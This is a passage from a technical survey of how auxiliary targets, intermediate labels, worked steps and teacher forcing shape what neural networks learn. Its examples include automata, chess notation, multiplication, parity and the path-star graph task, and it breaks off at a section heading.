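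In a two-dimensional world, agents correctly chose the odd one out 91.3 percent of the time when trained with explanations as targets and 61.9 percent without them. In a three-dimensional world, the figures were 92.7 and 29.5 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. In the two-dimensional world, agents trained without explanations learned the easiest features. They solved the task when the odd one out differed in position, partly solved it for colour, and made little progress on shape or texture.

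Explanations didn't help when the agents received them as inputs. Agents that both received and predicted explanations did worse than agents that only predicted them. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that the agents copied the explanation from input to output without learning the structure of the task. The comparison is somewhat uneven because explanations of the outcome came too late to inform the agents' choice, although descriptions of the objects came early enough that they could have.

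Explanations also influenced which of several equally successful rules the agents learned. In one experiment, the correct object in training was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so choosing by any one of these features earned the full reward. At test time, a different object was unique in each feature. Agents trained without explanations chose by colour 55.4 percent of the time and by shape 24.2 percent. Agents trained to predict explanations that mentioned only shape chose by shape 87.5 percent of the time. The explanations did not change the rewards, so the extra target alone shifted the agents away from colour, the easiest feature.

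### Predicting the hidden state

Dan, Bastani and Roth (2022) provide a closer match to the chess example in *Understanding Robust Generalization in Learning Regular Languages*. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal memory, to classify strings of zeros and ones. One task was to decide whether the number of zeros was a multiple of three. A finite automaton can solve this by moving between a few states as it reads, and its current state is the hidden state. The extra target was the automaton's state after each symbol.

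Every network easily handled test strings from the training conditions, with or without the extra target. The researchers then changed the probabilities used to generate the strings, which made the strings longer on average.

| Task: is the number of zeros a multiple of... | Trained on answers only | Also trained to predict states |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.1% | 98.7% |
| 4 | 64.6% | 97.6% |
| 5 | 65.2% | 93.0% |

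More data did not make up for leaving out the extra target. On a related task, deciding whether the number of zeros was odd, networks trained only on answers levelled off at about 66 percent accuracy on the changed strings.

Dan and colleagues explain the difference with two bounds on the error under new conditions. Let T be the length of the string, |S| the number of states and ε the largest change in the symbol probabilities in any state. For a model that maps whole strings to answers, the change in conditions adds at most 2T|S|^(T+1)ε to the error. For a model that learns each transition between states and chains them, it adds at most 2T²ε. With two states and a string of ten symbols, the bounds are 40,960ε and 200ε. The gap arises because small changes in symbol probabilities compound over the length of a string and can produce very different strings, while the automaton still makes the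 same few transitions.

A loose upper bound doesn't prove that a method will fail, and the networks trained only on answers did much better than their bound implied. The second bound also applies to a model built explicitly from transitions, and a recurrent network with an extra target only approximates such a model.

Training a model to predict states requires knowing the automaton. Dan and colleagues therefore also tried a target that anyone could compute without that knowledge, the number of zeros, and grouped all counts above eight into one class. On the odd-or-even task, this raised accuracy on the changed strings by 5 to 8 percent, less than predicting the states did.

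### Intermediate targets for hard tasks

Some tasks seem almost impossible to learn from final answers alone. In *Knowledge Matters*, Gülçehre and Bengio (2016) generated images containing three simple shapes at various sizes and rotations, and asked whether all three were the same kind. Standard methods did no better than chance. They then split the network in two, training the first part to identify the shape at each location and the second to answer the question from those predictions. This network learned the task quickly. They concluded that training on answers alone gets stuck even though a good solution exists.

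Ramapuram and Webb (2018) later solved the same task without intermediate targets in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*. They used a small ordinary network with newer training techniques, such as batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. On a training set of 80,000 images, their error was 1 percent, compared with a test error of 6.7 percent for Gülçehre and Bengio's best network with hints. Even a reproduction of the original network made progress after more than 1,000 passes through the data. So in this task, the intermediate targets made up for weaker training methods.

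*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proved that in other tasks the gap is fundamental. Its main example is parity, where the model receives d bits and must output whether the number of ones in a particular half of them is odd or even. The input doesn't indicate which half. With 32 bits, the answer depends on 16 of them, and the gradient towards a parity of that many inputs is extremely weak.

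The intermediate labels break the problem into easy steps, each of which depends on only two bits or two earlier labels. They give the parity of each of the eight pairs of relevant bits, then of the four groups of four, then of the two groups of eight. With these labels, the number of training steps needed grows polynomially with d, but without them the model stays close to chance unless the number of steps grows exponentially. In one experiment, a standard transformer trained without the labels showed no learning on 32 bits after more than two million steps, while the same network learned the task easily with them.

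The labels here are tokens in the sequence, and the model trains with teacher forcing, so it predicts each token from the true earlier ones. After training, it reads its own predicted labels instead. Wies and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong final answer is then at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps, each measured with true labels for the earlier steps. The 32-bit case has 15 steps, including the answer, so if each has an error rate of 0.1 percent, the chance of a wrong final answer is at most 1.5 percent.

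The benefit depends on training the model to predict the labels. If the labels were only inputs, the model could get the answer from the last two and would learn nothing about the bits.

The impossibility result for parity covers only gradient descent on exact gradients, and Wies and colleagues note that other researchers have learned parities efficiently with random batches and specially designed starting weights. They also prove more generally that, with enough intermediate labels, any function computable in polynomial time is efficiently learnable. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions can't be learned efficiently from the answers alone. But the number of labels in these proofs grows with the size of the problem, and the proofs require much more than a single rating or diagnosis. Whether a fixed number of labels could give a similar advantage is an open question.

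### When extra targets fail

A target helps only if predicting it requires something the model also needs to produce the answer. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the explanations with random ones unrelated to the room, the benefit disappeared. Training agents to reconstruct the whole image, a target with far more information, was not enough to teach them the task either. When only position and colour mattered, agents learned just as fast without explanations. Lampinen and colleagues also cite work by Hase and Bansal that found no improvement from using explanations as targets in language tasks.

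Even a related target may leave out some of the information needed for the answer. Xie and colleagues' theorem excludes this case by assuming that z depends on every part of w. In their land-cover experiment, predicting the climate lowered accuracy under the original conditions by more than three points, possibly because features useful for predicting climate omit some of the differences between land types.

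An extra target can also compete with the answer for the network's capacity. Suppose the input is two independent numbers, x₁ and x₂, each with variance 1, and a linear network with one hidden unit has to predict both x₁, the answer, and x₂, the extra target. If the extra target has more weight in the loss than the answer, the best solution uses the hidden unit only for x₂, and the network learns nothing about the answer. If the extra target has less weight, the best solution uses the unit only for x₁. With two hidden units, the network can predict both. This fits with Caruana and de Sa's observation that larger networks favoured extra targets over extra inputs.

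A model can also learn a shortcut for predicting a target. In chess, a model asked to name the piece on f1 could often be right without tracking any moves, by learning that f1, where a bishop starts, usually holds a bishop. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) reports a similar problem in transformers that learned to track the states of automata but could fail on sequences from new conditions. With parity, this may be because they counted the ones and then worked out whether the total was odd or even, which would make unfamiliar totals difficult. Dan and colleagues' count of zeros could encourage the same procedure, which may be one reason the count helped less than the automaton's states.

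Training transformers to write out each state, and biasing them towards recent tokens, led them to step-by-step solutions that also worked on longer sequences. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) took models that write out states and tested them on combinations of symbols they had not seen together in training. The models succeeded, which ruled out the kind of shortcut found for parity, but not every other shortcut.

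A model can learn the extra target without using it for the answer, as Balogh and Jelasity's chess model sometimes did with the board. Gülçehre and Bengio's design prevents this, because the second part of their network can answer only from the shapes that the first part predicted. But any mistake in those predictions carries over to the answer.

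## State written into the sequence: chess notation and worked steps

An annotation in the sequence is first a target the model predicts and then an input to its later predictions. In the chess experiment by Toshniwal and colleagues, both roles affect what the model learns. They trained a 12-layer transformer with the GPT-2-small design from random weights on 15,000, 50,000 or 200,000 games. They put a piece letter before a random share p of the moves in training and used no letters at test time.

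Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per move. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely moves. The researchers tried six values of p from 5 to 100 percent, and the table compares the best one with training on bare moves. The last two columns come from 1,000 test positions, each 51 to 100 moves into a game. In each position, the model was given the starting square of a piece other than a pawn and predicted where the piece would land.

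| Training games | Best p | Perplexity, bare / with letters | Legal landing squares, bare / with letters | Wrong-piece errors, bare / with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 25% | 23.6 / 15.9 | 74.0% / 88.4% | 168 / 20 |
| 50,000 | 25% | 11.6 / 10.4 | 92.9% / 94.9% | 16 / 3 |
| 200,000 | 15% | 7.7 / 7.4 | 97.7% / 97.0% | 1 / 0 |

The letters helped most when games were scarce, but extra games helped more than the letters did. A model trained on 50,000 games without letters had lower perplexity than one trained on 15,000 games with them.

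A wrong-piece error occurs when the model predicts a landing square that the piece could not reach on any board, as if a bishop moved like a knight. The letters nearly eliminated these errors, but they improved little beyond the part of the hidden state that they name. For example, they did not teach the model to notice blocked paths. With 15,000 training games, the model trained without letters made 48 predictions that ran through another piece, and the model trained with them made 58. Both counts are about 6 percent of the predictions without a wrong-piece error.

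### How a letter changes the training signal

Suppose that after h7h6 in the earlier game, each of White's 13 movable pieces is equally likely to move. In bare notation, the lowest possible loss on the starting square is log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits. A model can reach this loss by assigning equal probability to the 13 squares that hold movable pieces, even if it doesn't represent which piece stands on each.

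With a piece letter, the same 3.7 bits split into two parts. Two of the 13 pieces are bishops, so the loss is log₂(13/2), about 2.7 bits, on the letter B and 1 bit on the choice between c1 and f1. But a model that doesn't track which squares hold bishops still has a loss of 3.7 bits on the starting square after B. It can remove the extra 2.7 bits only by learning where the bishops are. In bare notation, the same gap causes no avoidable error until the landing square.

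The letter then reduces the need to track pieces, since B already identifies the piece on f1. Letters earlier in the game can also replace tracking. If every move has one, the model can identify the piece on f3 by finding the last move that ended there and copying its letter. Without letters, it has to follow the piece back to the square where it began the game.

A low p leaves many cases in which copying fails. For a piece that has moved four times, the chance that none of those moves has a letter is 52 percent at p = 15 percent, 6 percent at p = 50 percent, and zero at p = 100 percent. Toshniwal and colleagues explain the best values of p similarly, saying that small values give too little training signal and large ones make training too unlike the test.

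### What the failure at 100 percent shows

The perplexity at p = 100 percent was too high to plot, but even a model that tracked the board perfectly could produce it. In training, a letter followed every move except the last, so the model learned to give squares almost no probability right after a move. The test excludes the letters and measures how the model divides its remaining probability among the squares, which training did not teach it to do accurately.

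The researchers also tested a version that used the same training sequences but kept the letters at test time. Trained on 200,000 games, it had a perplexity of 7.2. Given a piece letter, it predicted the square of a movable piece of that type 99.9 percent of the time. So training on fully lettered games teaches a model to track pieces when the letters are present at test time. The experiment doesn't show whether such a model can track them from bare moves.

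Toshniwal and colleagues trained no probes, but a probe could help explain the high perplexity on bare games. Researchers would train it to decode the board from the model's activations on lettered games, then apply it to bare games. If it still recovered the board, the high perplexity would be a problem of format. If it failed, the cause would remain unclear, because an unfamiliar format can also disrupt the activations.

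A cleaner test would keep the piece letters but make one wrong, for instance by writing B before the knight move g1f3. If the probe then showed a bishop on f3, the model would be copying letters, and if it showed a knight, the model would be replaying moves. Explaining away predicts a bishop, because copying is the easier rule and always works in training. Brief further training on bare games would provide another check, because a model that was only unfamiliar with the format should catch up much faster than a new model would learn.

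### State descriptions in ordinary text

Ordinary text has hidden states too, such as which doors in a story are locked. In *Language Modeling with Latent Situations*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2022) fine-tuned a small language model on 1,000 passages from a text adventure game. Some passages came with statements of the current situation, such as "the door is locked". These statements served as extra training targets, which a separate output module learned to predict from the model's encoding of the text. The finished model generated text without that module.

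The measure was the share of generated actions that were possible in the game.

| Training data | Possible actions |
|---|---|
| 1,000 passages, no states | 79.4% |
| 1,000 passages, 500 with states | 80.5% |
| 1,000 passages, all with states | 81.5% |
| 1,000 passages, 500 with states and 500 with inferred states | 83.4% |
| 10,000 passages, no states | 83.6% |

To infer the missing states, the model proposed several descriptions for each passage, and the method kept the one that best fitted the preceding text and best predicted what came next. With these inferred states added, 500 annotations helped about as much as 9,000 more passages. The standard errors are between 1.4 and 2.5 percentage points, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

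The choice of facts also mattered. Descriptions of the entire house gave 78.0 percent, no better than using no descriptions. They included rooms the player had not yet seen, and the model could not learn to derive those parts because the text doesn't determine them. The states in the table covered only facts that the player knew and that could affect the next action.

Li and colleagues also had GPT-3, a much larger model, write out the state before judging whether each sentence of a short story was plausible. This required no training, only examples in the prompt. With states in all the examples, accuracy rose from 59.5 to 70.7 percent. When they used the same space for more examples without states, accuracy was only 60.5 percent. They ran each test once.

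Developers can also mix such exercises into a larger training set. *ChessGPT* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) included 1.9 million synthetic chess exercises in its training data, some of which asked for the board after a list of moves. On a test of tracking pieces in short games, the trained model scored 99.5 percent, compared with 23.2 percent for the same model before this training. The data also included more than 17 million ordinary games, so the exercises may not account for most of the improvement.

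### Working on the page and working internally

GPT-3 wrote the state down and then read it back. A scratchpad or chain of thought extends this to a series of worked steps before the answer. *Show Your Work* (2021), an early study of the method, had language models predict a program's output by first writing its trace, which lists the lines executed in order and the values of the variables after each one. This greatly improved their predictions.

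A model that succeeds with written steps can get from each step to the next when it can read the earlier ones, but it may not be able to do the whole computation internally. Each written token gives the model another pass through its layers and a place to store a result. Without the steps, it has to do the whole computation during its passes over the input and the answer.

*Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) used probes to look for this internal computation in models solving multi-step problems. When a model was only prompted to answer without writing steps, the probes detected the first value and the final result but hardly any of the values between them. In a model trained to answer without writing steps, the intermediate values appeared one after another in successive layers.

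### Removing the steps gradually

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced the goal of training with worked steps that the finished model does not write. It trained a model to imitate the activations of a teacher that writes the steps. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a simpler method that worked better. They trained a model to write every step, then repeatedly deleted a few tokens from the start of the working and continued training, until only the question and answer remained.

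For 12 × 34, the working is 48 + 360 and the answer is 408. After s tokens of the working are deleted, the loss is −log p(remaining steps, answer | question). The model can already do the rest of the problem from the full working, so each deletion requires it to compute only a little more internally. The remaining steps are still training targets, and they also show where the calculation is heading.

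Deng and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers.

| Digits in each number | Trained without steps | Steps removed gradually | Steps still written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 7 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 9 | 0% | 99% | 100% |

The teacher-based method reached only 10 percent on five-digit numbers. On nine-digit numbers, a model trained by gradually removing the 246 tokens of working answered about 11 times as fast as one that wrote them.

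The training is fragile, though. Deleting eight tokens per pass through the data worked on seven-digit numbers, but deleting sixteen did not. Training also failed to recover from a drop in accuracy unless the researchers reset the optimizer, which keeps running statistics about past gradients, after each deletion. They also had to delete at least one extra token in about 2 percent of cases to give the model some practice at the next stage. This works much like annotation dropout. Even with these measures, one of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random starting point failed.

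Deleting from the end of the working was much less successful than deleting from the start. Deng and colleagues suspect that the model can spread the early steps over the positions in the question, while the late steps have to fit into the few positions just before the answer.

Results were weaker on grade-school word problems. Mistral 7B, a larger model, scored 38 percent when trained without steps, 51 percent after the steps were gradually removed from training, and 68 percent when it still wrote out the steps. Gradual removal helped Phi-3 less, with scores of 28 percent without steps, 31 percent after gradual removal, and 74 percent with written steps.

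### What the model learns when the steps disappear

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined how gradually removing worked steps during training affects a network's internal computation. They trained two-layer transformers from random weights to multiply four-digit numbers. Gradual removal gave 100 percent accuracy, while training without steps gave less than 1 percent. A 12-layer network trained without steps did no better.

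The hidden state in this task is a running sum, for each digit of the answer, of the relevant products and the carry. For 12 × 34, the units sum is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens sum is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which gives the digit 0 and a carry of 1. The hundreds sum is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408. Linear probes recovered these sums much more accurately from the network trained by gradual removal. Its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the sequence, and its second layer retrieved those needed for each digit of the answer.

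The network trained without steps never learned the four middle digits of the eight-digit answer. Those digits kept producing error and gradients, but training was stuck. Unexplained error is therefore necessary for learning the computation but not always enough.

Bai and colleagues then taught a model the running sums without written steps. They attached a small linear output to two parts of the second layer and trained it to predict the sum for each digit. With this extra target, the same two-layer design reached 99 percent accuracy. At least in this task, much of the benefit of written steps seems to come from specifying which quantities to compute, and the network doesn't need to write them down.

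Parity is another task in which intermediate labels make learning possible. In the earlier work by Wies and colleagues, the model still had to write those labels when answering. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer can learn to answer without writing them. The labels again form a tree of pairwise results. Training removes one level of the tree at a time, so learning the parity of k bits hidden among n takes log₂ k stages, and the number of examples grows polynomially with n.

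In their experiment, the answer depended on 16 of 30 bits. A four-layer network trained first with all the intermediate results, then without eight of them, then without four more, and finally without the last two. The loss jumped at each removal and quickly fell back to near zero. By the end, the network answered every validation example correctly from the bits alone, and each layer computed one level of the tree.

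The proof depends on a simplified transformer tailored to the task. Huang and colleagues fix in advance which layer handles which level of the tree, restrict what each position can attend to, and round the attention weights to whole numbers after each update. The network still has to learn which bits matter, but an ordinary transformer would also have to learn how to organise the computation.

The number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can internalize. *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* used probes to show that the second step emerged around layer 20 in a three-step problem and around layer 23 in a four-step problem. On five-step problems, the model ran out of layers before the last two steps. Multiplication and parity are easier to internalize because many of their steps can run in parallel. A model may have to write out a long chain in which every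 step needs the previous result.

### Program traces

Programs are a plentiful source of written state, because a computer can run them and record every variable. This record, called a trace, is a derived annotation because the code and its input determine it. *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses traces to supply worked steps that are certain to match what the program did.

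Raw execution traces are often long and hard to use. *ExecVerify* (2026) cites an earlier finding that giving a model raw traces can make it worse at repairing programs, and instead turns them into questions about the order in which lines run and how data moves through the program. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), a language model rewrites traces as plain explanations, partly because an explanation can include the purpose of an operation. The paper's data come from about 30 million functions in basic code sources and another 35,000 from competitive programming problems.

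Long executions are a problem even when the trace is a target. *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025) finds that writing out every intermediate state of a long execution can be impractical or inaccurate. Predictions are more accurate when the model keeps only the current state in a scratchpad and updates it as the program runs. If the hidden state were a chessboard, the model would rewrite the board after each move, so it would not have to consult the whole game.

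Some newer methods also change the model's reward. *CodeReasoner* (2025) argues that training models to imitate worked examples often fails to prepare them for different kinds of problem, so it adds reinforcement learning. *StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that rewarding only the final output lets a model reach correct answers through inconsistent reasoning. It inserts print statements into programs and trains the model to predict what each one prints. The reward for each intermediate prediction depends on how much it helps with later ones.

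Their model scored 82.9 percent on REval, a test of predicting how programs execute, compared with 72.3 percent for the 7-billion-parameter version of CodeReasoner. REval is close to what the model practised, so the model's improvement at writing programs suggests a general benefit more strongly than the REval score does. It doesn't establish that the model runs the code internally as it writes.

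### When a tool's output goes missing

Some models depend on a tool for the intermediate result. In *The Bicameral Model*, Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu (2026) connected two copies of a small language model through their activations. One copy answers the question, and the other can use a calculator. The first copy receives the calculator's output only through the connection, never as text, and training changes only the connection.

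If every training example includes a calculator result, the first copy never learns what to do without one. When the second copy failed to call the calculator, the first could produce spaces indefinitely. Flamant and colleagues fixed this by omitting about one calculator call in 250 during training, so that the first copy learned to continue with its best estimate. Much higher omission rates made the second copy worse at its own task.

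This small amount of annotation dropout taught the pair how to respond to a missing result but not how to calculate it. On arithmetic problems, the pair scored 95.7 percent with the calculator and 29.2 percent without it. A single copy working alone scored 37.7 percent, and a pair trained without the calculator from the start scored 46.2 percent. On word problems, removing the calculator also brought back some of the old behaviour. About 41 percent of answers never finished, and nearly all of those ended in long runs of blank space.

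## When the earlier part of an answer gives away the rest

Worked steps help a model when each step makes the next one easier to compute. But teacher forcing also gives the model the earlier part of the true answer, which can give away the rest. That earlier part then acts as a derived annotation, since the model could have computed it from the question. The model can use it to predict the later part without learning to compute that part from the question.

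Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed the path-star task to isolate this problem. Several arms leave a start node, and the model must write out the arm that ends at a given goal. Here is a small graph from Frydenlund's *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (2024):

```
      8 → 2 → 7
    ↗
  4 → 9 → 1 → 3
    ↘
      5 → 10 → 6
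```

The model reads the graph as a list of edges, not as a drawing. The edges come in random order (for example, 2→7, 4→5, 1→3, 10→6, 4→8, 9→1, 8→2, 4→9, 5→10), followed by the start, 4, and the goal, 7. The correct answer is the path 4 8 2 7.

To choose 8 over 9 and 5, the model can trace back from the goal, 7, to 2 and then to 8. Teacher forcing makes the later nodes much easier to predict. Given the true prefix 4 8, the model can find the only edge that starts at 8 and copy its other end, 2. Given 4 8 2, it can get 7 the same way. A model that only copies has no loss on 2 or 7, and a loss of log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits, on 8. When it writes its own answer, it picks an arm at random and follows it to the end, reaching the wrong node two times in three.

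### Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing prevents the model from learning the search:

1. Teacher forcing splits the answer into separate predictions, each of which has the true earlier tokens as extra input.
2. For every node after the first, that input allows a simple copying rule, which the model learns quickly. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues.
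3. Once the model has learned the rule, the later nodes produce almost no error, so they no longer train the search.
4. Only the first node still requires the search, and it provides too little guidance for the model to learn it.

To support the last step of the argument, they consider a search made of several operations. Suppose the search takes four lookups, and the model could learn any of ten operations for each, such as "output the token k places before this node in the list". That gives 10,000 combinations. One wrong lookup usually makes the predicted node wrong, so the loss doesn't reward partial progress. Under these assumptions, they show that learning time grows exponentially with the number of steps in the search. But the path-star search repeats the same operation at every step, so a model that tends to reuse one operation would have only ten options to try. Because of this exception,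 which they acknowledge, the evidence for the last step of the argument is mainly experimental.

For each graph shape, they trained models on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. GPT-Mini (a 12-layer transformer) and Mamba (a recurrent model) started from random weights, and GPT-2 Large (also a transformer) was pretrained. The researchers also tried two changes to training. "Teacherless" training replaces the true prefix with identical dummy tokens, so the model has to predict the whole path from the graph and the question. Reversed training has the model write the path from goal to start, which takes one lookup per node.

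Each cell in the table gives accuracy in percent for GPT-Mini, GPT-2 Large and Mamba, in that order. Arm lengths include the start node.

| Graph | Standard | Teacherless | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 49.8 / 48.9 / 48.5 | 99.9 / 99.9 / 0.0 | 99.7 / 99.9 / 98.5 |
| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 49.1 / 49.2 / 48.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 99.8 / 99.9 / 96.2 |
| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 19.1 / 19.4 / 20.2 | 0.0 / 99.0 / 0.0 | 100 / 99.6 / 99.1 |
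| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 8.1 / 10.3 / 9.3 | 0.0 / 97.8 / 0.0 | 99.8 / 99.8 / 99.5 |
| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 0.0 / 3.5 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 99.9 / 0.0 |

On graphs with up to ten arms, models trained the standard way did about as well as choosing an arm at random. To check for the copying rule, the researchers supplied a random neighbour of the start as the first node. The models then followed that neighbour's arm to its end at least 95.9 percent of the time, except on the 20-arm graphs, where they struggled to fit even the training data. Given the correct first node, GPT-Mini rarely made a mistake even on arms of 40 nodes, so the problem was not small errors building up over a long answer.

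Teacherless training let GPT-2 Large learn several of the shapes. It learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as expected if it was working backwards. Most of the zeros in that column come from models that could not fit their training data, so removing the prefix also makes training harder.

In another test, GPT-2 Large had to predict only the first node, with no later nodes to copy. It still scored only 50.2 percent on graphs with two arms of five nodes. The copying rule therefore doesn't seem to interfere directly with learning the first node. It leaves that node as the only target that requires a search, and the node is hard to learn even on its own. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reproduces both the chance-level accuracy and the difficulty of learning the first node in isolation.

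### Frydenlund's reply

Frydenlund confirmed the failure in smaller transformers and then looked for other causes. One was the shuffled edge list. When each arm's edges stayed together and the question came before the graph, standard models learned the task in every run with two to five arms. But that version is much easier because the model can find the first node by looking back a fixed number of places from the goal.

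Overfitting was another cause. Training on the same graph with different goals reduced it, and some encoder-decoder models then learned the shuffled task with teacher forcing. Encoder-decoder models can relate every edge to every other edge before they start to answer. No decoder-only model, the usual design for language models, learned the shuffled task. Each position in these models can use only what comes before it.

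*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) found several ways for decoder-only models to learn the graph search. "Supervision adulteration" means giving the model extra information that spoils the training signal. Here, the model sees the true prefix and the edge list, so most of the targets train it to copy. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe the same effect, but Frydenlund disagrees with them about the remedy. He argues that the model needs practice at parts of the search, and that it can learn the whole search from them even if it keeps copying the other nodes.

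The remedies provide that practice in different ways:

- Masking hides or replaces some of the true prefix. If a blank hides the 8 in 4 8 2 7, the model can't use the edge 8→2 to predict 2. It can instead find the node before 7, which is one step of the two-step search for 8.
- Ranking trains the model to score all the remaining nodes of the path at once. Before it has seen 8, it must score 8 above 2, 2 above 7, and all three above nodes on other arms. The loss for each pair is max(0, 1 − (sⱼ − sₖ)), where sⱼ is the score of the node that should rank higher.
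- Training mostly on trees adds forks along the way to the goal. At each fork, the model has to write the branch without the goal first, so it practises finding the goal from different distances.
- Varying the goal lets it be any node on the arm after the start. If the goal is 2, finding the first node takes one step back, compared with two steps when the goal is 7.
- Varying the arm length also produces shorter searches.

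Frydenlund trained small transformers, most with eight layers, on up to 100 million newly generated graphs, with the question first. Every run without a remedy still failed. The table gives the percentage of runs that exceeded 95 percent accuracy with 2, 3, 4 and 5 arms, in that order. Most cells are based on five runs per number of arms.

| Remedy | 5 nodes per arm | 7 nodes | 9 nodes | 12 nodes |
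|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking stretches of the prefix | 100 / 100 / 100 / 60 | 80 / 40 / 20 / 40 | 40 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 (2 arms only) |
| Ranking future nodes | 100 / 100 / 100 / 80 | 100 / 100 / 80 / 60 | 100 / 100 / 100 / 60 | 100 / 100 / 60 / 0 |
| Training mostly on trees | 100 / 100 / 100 / 100 | 60 / 100 / 20 / 60 | 80 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Varying the goal | 100 / 100 / 80 / 40 | 100 / 80 / 20 / 40 | not tested | not tested |
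| Varying arm length up to the number shown | 100 / 100 / 100 / 100 | 60 / 20 / 0 / 0 | 40 / 20 / 0 / 0 | 0 (2 arms only) |

Every remedy stops working as the graphs grow. Ranking works on larger graphs than the others, though it is no longer pure next-token prediction. With 15 nodes per arm, it succeeded in three of five runs on graphs with two arms and in none on graphs with three arms. The failed ranking runs still scored well above chance, so longer training might have helped. Most of the failed runs with masking or trees on graphs of nine or more nodes per arm did not score well above chance.

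Frydenlund does not solve the scaling problem, but one experiment suggests that the difficulty is more in reconstructing an arm from shuffled edges than in choosing between arms. Before answering, the model had to list the first node of each arm together with the node at its end, in numerical order. Only four of 80 runs learned the task. When the list was sorted by first node, the models listed the first nodes correctly but could not match them to the ends of their arms, even though following an arm outwards involves no choices.

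### Inserting a later node before the hard one

*Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) changes the training text but keeps ordinary next-token prediction. The method copies a later part of the answer to a point just before the difficult choice and puts markers around it. In the example, 4 8 2 7 could become 4 [2] 8 2 7. The model has to predict the first 2 before it sees 8, so it can't copy the 2 from the edge 8→2. Once it has written 2, it needs only one step back along that edge to find 8. About half of the training examples have no insertion, which makes this a form of annotation dropout.

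The experiments used a pretrained Llama model with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 200,000 examples. With five-node arms, ordinary training gave 50 percent accuracy for 2 arms, 20 percent for 5 arms and 5 percent for 20 arms. Training with insertions gave 100 percent in all three cases, even when the model answered without first writing an inserted node.

Longer arms made the task harder, and with two arms of ten nodes, the model still scored 50 percent when it answered directly. When it first wrote some later nodes itself, it scored 91 percent if the inserted part had varied in training and 57 percent if training had always inserted the same positions. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with insertions scored 100 percent on this graph without writing anything extra.

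The larger model also scored 100 percent after ordinary training on graphs with two or five arms of five nodes, so teacher forcing doesn't always fail on the path-star task. Bachmann and Nagarajan had acknowledged that this could happen, because pretraining may already have taught a model some of the search. The larger model still scored at chance after ordinary training on graphs with 20 arms or with arms of ten nodes.

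### Predicting several tokens at once

In multi-token prediction, a model has extra outputs that predict tokens further ahead from the same prefix. After reading the graph and the start node 4, a model with one extra output has the loss −log p₁(8) − log p₂(2), up to a constant factor. The second output must predict 2 without seeing 8. Developers already use multi-token prediction in large models such as DeepSeek-V3.

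*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on graphs with two arms of five nodes. Models trained on next-token prediction stayed at 50 percent accuracy with more data and at larger sizes. Models trained to predict one extra token reached 100 percent accuracy with 500,000 training examples, even though they used only their ordinary next-token output at test time.

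The next experiment used binary trees in which every node on the way to the goal has two branches, so the model can't just copy the next node. Next-token training began to work on these trees and improved with more data, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. That advantage can't come from blocking the copying rule, because the rule doesn't work on these trees. Multi-token prediction also helped with a logic task, finding values that satisfy a set of true-or-false conditions. Accuracy rose from 10.4 percent with next-token training to 87.5 percent when the model predicted seven tokens at a time.

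Huang and colleagues analysed the mechanism in a simplified two-layer transformer, on a graph with two arms of three nodes. The extra target is the goal, which always appears one place before the end of the prompt, so predicting it trains the first layer to look back one place. Each edge in the list is written as a node followed by the next node, so looking back one place from the goal in the list gives the node before it, which the model needs. The second layer then only has to learn to find the goal in the list. With next-token training alone, the first gradient pushes the first layer away from looking back one place.

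In this case, predicting the extra target requires no search because the goal is already in the prompt. Predicting it helps because this trains an operation that the search also uses. The proof relies on strong simplifications, such as training the two layers one after the other, but an ordinary eight-layer transformer showed similar attention patterns on larger graphs.

Results for multi-token methods also depend on whether training uses a fixed set of graphs or new ones. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used a fixed set of 200,000 graphs and found that two earlier methods did worse than in their original studies, which generated new graphs for every batch. Frydenlund's remedies also depend on this. Varying the goal worked in 16 of 20 runs when the graphs were new, the question came first and there were fewer possible node labels, but in only 3 of 20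 under conditions closer to Bachmann and Nagarajan's.

### What separates the two accounts

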